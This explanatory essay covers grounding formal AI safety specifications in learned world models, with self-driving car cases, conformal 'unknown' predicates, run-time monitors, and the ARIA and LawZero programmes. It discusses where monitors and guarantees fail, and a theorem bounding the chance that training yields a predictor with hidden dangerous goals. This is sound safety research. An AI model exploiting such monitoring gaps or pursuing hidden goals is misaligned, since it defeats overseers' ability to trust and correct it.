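| Run-time monitoring | A fallback takes over when assumptions fail | False alarms, and a fallback that must be safe | Mistakes in ordinary conditions |
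| New human words for machine concepts | Rules can use distinctions the network makes | Experts' time | People who misunderstand the new word |

### A world model in named variables

Engineers would have less to translate if the world model used human terms from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices. People may find such a program readable because the language model learned from code written by people. They also suggest inferring many candidate theories from data and favouring those that can be converted to natural language and back with little error.

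A limited vocabulary can make predictions worse. Suppose that a fifth of the people waiting at a kerb lean forward, and that 30% of these step out within two seconds, compared with 2% of the others. A network with an internal variable for leaning predicts 30% or 2%. A program whose only variable is "person at the kerb" predicts 7.6% for everyone, which is right on average. If the car uses the program's prediction and slows down whenever the risk is above 5%, it slows for everybody instead of only those who lean forward, and if the threshold is 10%, it slows for nobody. An engineer can add a variable for leaning, but only after noticing that it matters.

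Dalrymple and colleagues accept that interpretability and accuracy may sometimes conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. They suggest using different kinds of model for different parts of the system, with the most rigorous ones for the engineered parts, such as sensors.

Converting a theory to English and back shows whether English can express it. This would expose a variable that nobody can describe, but not one with a misleading description. Suppose one program translates variable v as "a pedestrian is ahead" and another translates that sentence back to v. The round trip recovers v exactly even if v is true of posters of people and false of people pushing bicycles. To find the error, someone would again have to judge particular scenes, by saying what the English theory implies about each one and comparing the answers with v.

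The most developed proposal of this kind comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates probabilities for statements in ordinary language, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each statement names a true-or-false variable, so the world model and the questions people ask it share a vocabulary.

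Before training, a program would convert measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations into records of fact, and almost all other data into records that somebody said something at a certain time. Whenever a record contains a claim, training would also have to include a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. In the vault example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "a guard said that the diamond is in the vault" would be separate variables. This should make the network more likely to represent the truth separately from what people say, a distinction that a human simulator lacks.

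Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a statement doesn't guarantee that the network interprets it as intended. They rely on what they call semantic anchoring, which means that a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with measurements and claims from many sources. They argue that a network that misinterpreted the statement would explain this data less well. They propose testing this assumption with paraphrases, translations and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state something as true or report that someone said it.

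Anchoring should work best for common words with many consequences. Text also contains information that street photographs lack. For example, a traffic code may state that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. But a mistake about a rare case barely worsens the overall fit, and it could remain unchanged after translation into French. A camera also produces pixels rather than statements. Under the rules for records, the data could include the fact that a detector returned "pedestrian", while the network would have to infer the presence of a pedestrian as a hidden variable.

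Bengio and colleagues argue that their format need not reduce predictive power, because it only adds information to the text. They have not yet tested this claim. They also note that the network could encode beliefs that no statement in its language expresses.

### Predicates that can be unknown

A classifier that must answer "yes" or "no" does not pass its uncertainty on to the verifier. Adding a third value, "unknown", lets the rule account for that uncertainty. In general, each unknown predicate should take whichever value makes the rule stricter. For example, the car should treat an unknown ped as true in G(ped → ¬move), and an unknown side of impact as frontal in the rule about staying put after a frontal collision.

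Conformal prediction is a standard statistical method for deciding when to answer "unknown". Suppose a classifier gives higher scores to scenes that look more like they contain a pedestrian. Engineers use the tenth-lowest score among 999 labelled pedestrian scenes as a threshold, and "pedestrian" remains a possible answer for any scene that scores above it. A new pedestrian scene from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold.

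Developers of a self-driving car can use scenes with pedestrians to find the score below which "pedestrian" stops being a possible answer, and empty scenes to find the score above which "no pedestrian" stops being possible. If only one answer is possible, the predicate takes that value. Otherwise its value is unknown. The car may move only when "no pedestrian" is the sole possible answer.

To see the cost, suppose the scores of both kinds of scene follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for empty roads and on 4 for pedestrians. With a 1% error rate for each kind, the two thresholds are 1.67 and 2.33. A score between them means "unknown", which happens on 3.7% of empty roads. Another 1% of empty roads score above 2.33 and count as having a pedestrian, so the car stops needlessly in 4.7% of empty scenes. A stricter limit on misses is more expensive:

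| Pedestrian scenes missed | Fewest labelled pedestrian scenes required | Empty scenes in which the car must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 39% |

A better classifier would separate the curves further and cause fewer unnecessary stops. With this one, a car that misses only one pedestrian scene in 10,000 stops so often that it is hardly usable, and engineers will be tempted to weaken the rule. Uber, for example, delayed emergency braking because of false alarms. The rule also requires that stopping be safe, and it is not safe on a railway crossing.

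The 1% limit is an average over all pedestrian scenes. If people pushing bicycles appear in 0.5% of those scenes, the car can miss every one and still meet the limit. Engineers could calibrate a separate threshold for people with bicycles, but they would first have to think of treating this group separately, and they would need at least 99 labelled examples. Any mistakes in the labels would also affect the threshold.

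"Unknown" therefore helps most with scenes that the classifier scores as ambiguous, such as a figure in fog. It does not help when the classifier gives a clearly visible person with a bicycle a score typical of an empty road.

LawZero's predictor would use the same three values, answering "true" or "false" only when its estimate is close enough to 1 or 0. Bengio and colleagues define a failure as more confidence than the evidence supports. With their parameter ρ at 0.02, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 99% when exact reasoning from the data would give less than 98%, or below 1% when exact reasoning would give more than 2%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training if training converges to the exact probabilities for nearly all questions. This definition compares the predictor's estimates with what the data imply, so it doesn't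 detect errors that the data support.

In its summary of a 2025 talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the intended result as a system that may withhold knowledge but will not lie. For a safety rule, withheld knowledge causes delays and blocked actions, which are usually better than a false "no".

### Agreement among several groundings

Engineers can use several groundings instead of one cautious one, and let the car move only if all of them indicate that the road is empty. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation from safety engineering, in which two components that fail independently with probability 1/n each will both fail with probability 1/n². They mention cars that detect objects separately by camera, radar and laser.

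A small share of common errors removes most of this benefit. Suppose each grounding misses 1% of pedestrians, and a tenth of these misses come from a cause that affects all groundings at once. Suppose also that each gives a false alarm on 1% of empty roads, independently of the others:

| Groundings | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if a tenth are shared | Empty scenes with a false alarm |
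|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 3% |

The second grounding still reduces misses ninefold, but the third adds almost nothing except false alarms.

Groundings can share errors if they rely on the same sensors, labelling conventions or pre-trained vision model. Several formal specifications can share an error if one language model wrote them all from the same English sentence.

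Engineers can't assume that two groundings make independent errors, and checking this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the two jointly miss at most 0.01% of pedestrians, engineers need to test about 30,000 pedestrian scenes and find no joint misses. They would need just as many scenes to show the same about one grounding.

Disagreement between two groundings may be more useful than agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A verifier could similarly search for a reachable latent state that only one of two groundings labels ped, and show the scene to a human reviewer. If only one grounding labels people pushing bicycles as ped, the search can find such a case even if nobody thought to test for bicycles. A random test would probably contain no such scene. The search finds nothing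 if both groundings fail to label the same people.

### Physical and system-level requirements

Some rules can be written without the word "pedestrian". A rule against hitting things, for example, requires only positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues report an argument by Seshia and colleagues (2022) that engineers can often formalise safety for a whole system even when they cannot define correctness for one component.

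A rule could require a car to be able to stop before it reaches any solid object that might enter its path, however the software classifies that object. At 43 mph (19.2 metres per second), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop. In the 2018 Uber test car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 108 metres away. The rule could have applied to her whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other".

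The car would still need to estimate whether the pedestrian might enter its path. Uber's software got this wrong partly because its predictions depended on how it labelled her. The rule could instead assume that any object beside the lane might move into it at walking pace, but the car would then slow down for rubbish bins. It might also brake for a plastic bag, because the rule does not distinguish a bag from a child.

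In the Cruise case, a simpler rule could require the car to stay where it is after any contact until a person has checked the surroundings. This rule doesn't depend on identifying which side of the car was hit. It requires a reliable contact sensor, which engineers can test by touching the car.

Physical rules leave out whatever depends on more than positions, speeds and forces. A car has to give way to a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and obey a police officer's hand signal, and neither duty follows from a ban on collisions. Discrimination, deception and psychological harm have no agreed physical measure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Formalising this rule would require a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person and the situation. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot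 "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is the reporter problem again.

Another proposal is a layered specification for cars, in which a full set of rules applies in the situations the designers modelled and a smaller core must hold everywhere else. Physical requirements seem well suited to the core, because they depend least on recognising what is on the road.

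### Monitoring the grounding's assumptions

A car can follow a smaller set of rules outside the modelled situations only if it detects that it has left those situations. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that world models usually don't represent operating assumptions explicitly, although a safety argument depends on them. If engineers validated a car for good visibility, the car must keep checking visibility and determine what it may safely do when visibility is no longer good.

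*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such checks into a system. Each learned component has a contract that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties its outputs should have. A pedestrian detector's output, for example, should include the supporting evidence, the time and place it applies to, and an estimate of uncertainty. When an assumption fails, the component reports "unknown" or "degraded" instead of its usual answer. A monitor then switches from the main controller to a simpler, verified one.

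Monitoring the weather or the sensors will not flag a person pushing a bicycle on a clear day, because every listed assumption holds. A monitor can also look for signs that the classifier is wrong, but such errors are rare, so false alarms are a problem. Hu and colleagues' monitor for image classifiers was about 80% accurate. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of wrong groundings and raises a false alarm on 20% of correct ones. If one scene in 10,000 is wrong, the monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms for every wrong scene.

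Checks for a particular symptom can be more precise. In Tempe, the label for the woman had changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back to "vehicle" by 4.2 seconds before the impact. A monitor that treated an object as unknown after two label changes could have started braking then, with about 80 metres left. This rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and nobody has reported how often labels changed for harmless objects on the same roads. The monitor would also miss an object with a stable but wrong label.

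The backup controller also needs correct predicates. If it uses the same pedestrian detector as the main controller, handing over control does not help. Physical measurements and separate sensors are therefore a better basis for the backup controller.

### New words for a machine's concepts

The designs so far keep human terms fixed and try to make the machine's variables match them. People could also learn the machine's concepts and use them in rules. This might help with categories that cut across human ones, such as a driving network's grouping of objects that move alike.

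Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions.

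The study had only four participants, but it shows that experts can learn something from a network's internal variables. It doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the same concept AlphaZero uses, because they learned from examples, and several concepts can fit the same examples, just as several groundings can fit the same labels. An engineer who wrote a rule using a concept learned this way could misunderstand which situations it covers. Chess players can also check the advice by playing on, which people can't do with a concept for road hazards.

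One way to limit misreference is to invent new words, as Hewitt and colleagues propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. They argue that a new word should be general enough to reuse but precise enough to be useful.

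Length and variety are easy to measure, so people could check whether the new words for them worked. A new word for something people cannot observe would need another test. To be useful in a specification, the word would also have to keep its meaning when engineers retrain the model, and somebody would have to establish that the situations it covers are the ones people want to forbid.

### ARIA and LawZero in late 2026

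Two well-funded programmes are working on parts of this problem. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on one of them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aims to let groups of AI agents model and verify critical systems. The original plan included AI systems trained to use the programme's tools, and applications in physical systems such as energy grids.

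In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. By then, the programme had decided to move £18 million from training AI systems to building tools, because AI had improved faster than expected. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and is instead backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme ends in late 2027.

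Part of the work is to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA earlier called for a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. The new plan uses the term "meta-ontology" for their shared foundation, which should be able to express and combine many existing kinds of model, including differential equations and models with discrete steps. Specifications could then set limits, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

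This would solve a mismatch between formal languages, which is different from the mismatch between a formal language and a network's internal variables. Ammann describes including neural networks as "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", because a network is a continuous function and the languages can already express continuous functions. That is true of the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, but it does not establish which internal states represent a pedestrian.

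In the plan, people must still check what specifications mean. Ammann writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare observations with the model. ARIA gives urgency and the pace of AI progress as its reasons for turning to cybersecurity, but the change probably also makes grounding easier. For example, a rule about which memory a program may read refers to something engineers can define exactly.

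LawZero has more money than ARIA's programme but is at an earlier stage. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million, partly for computing power. LawZero describes a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists requirements for converting data into facts and claims, but it doesn't give a complete algorithm or present a trained system.

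The paper's main theorem is about hidden goals rather than misreference. It shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers.

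Misreference could weaken this argument, because one misunderstood word can produce many wrong answers that agree with each other. A predictor whose idea of "harm" leaves out some kind of injury will underestimate the danger of every plan that causes that injury. The theorem does not cover a misunderstanding that the training data support, since it measures safety relative to what the data imply. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety case.

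### Whether formal guarantees can reach open-ended harms

Some critics doubt that better specification languages will help with the most serious risks. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to symbols in a model and never directly to the physical world. He thinks the systems relevant to the AI threats that concern people most are too complex to model in enough detail for a strong guarantee. He also doubts that AI will provide such models soon enough to help.

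Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to a similar objection. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

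The reply about uncertainty works for predictions but not for misreference, because engineers have no established way to estimate uncertainty about what predicates mean.

The argument from capable AI is less convincing. It gives some reason to think that accurate models can exist, but such a model may be expressed in the AI system's own variables, and it may be harder to translate the better it predicts things people don't understand. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

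Other approaches also rely on assumptions. Road-testing a car, for example, assumes that future roads will resemble past ones. This is a good reason to write the grounding's assumptions down next to the proof, where others can challenge them, but it does not show that a formal proof is worth the effort when the largest uncertainty is in the grounding.

Proponents have stronger evidence in narrower areas. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Even there, the proof depends on a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They want proofs to cover the hardware too, with devices that reveal tampering.

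Their example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens shows where the two sides might agree. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can check each order against the list exactly, and a proof can establish that the machine will never make a listed sequence. If the specification forbids any sequence that could harm people, someone has to predict the biological effects of sequences that nobody has made. A learned classifier could define "harmful" for the verifier, but a new pathogen would satisfy the specification if the classifier labelled it harmless.
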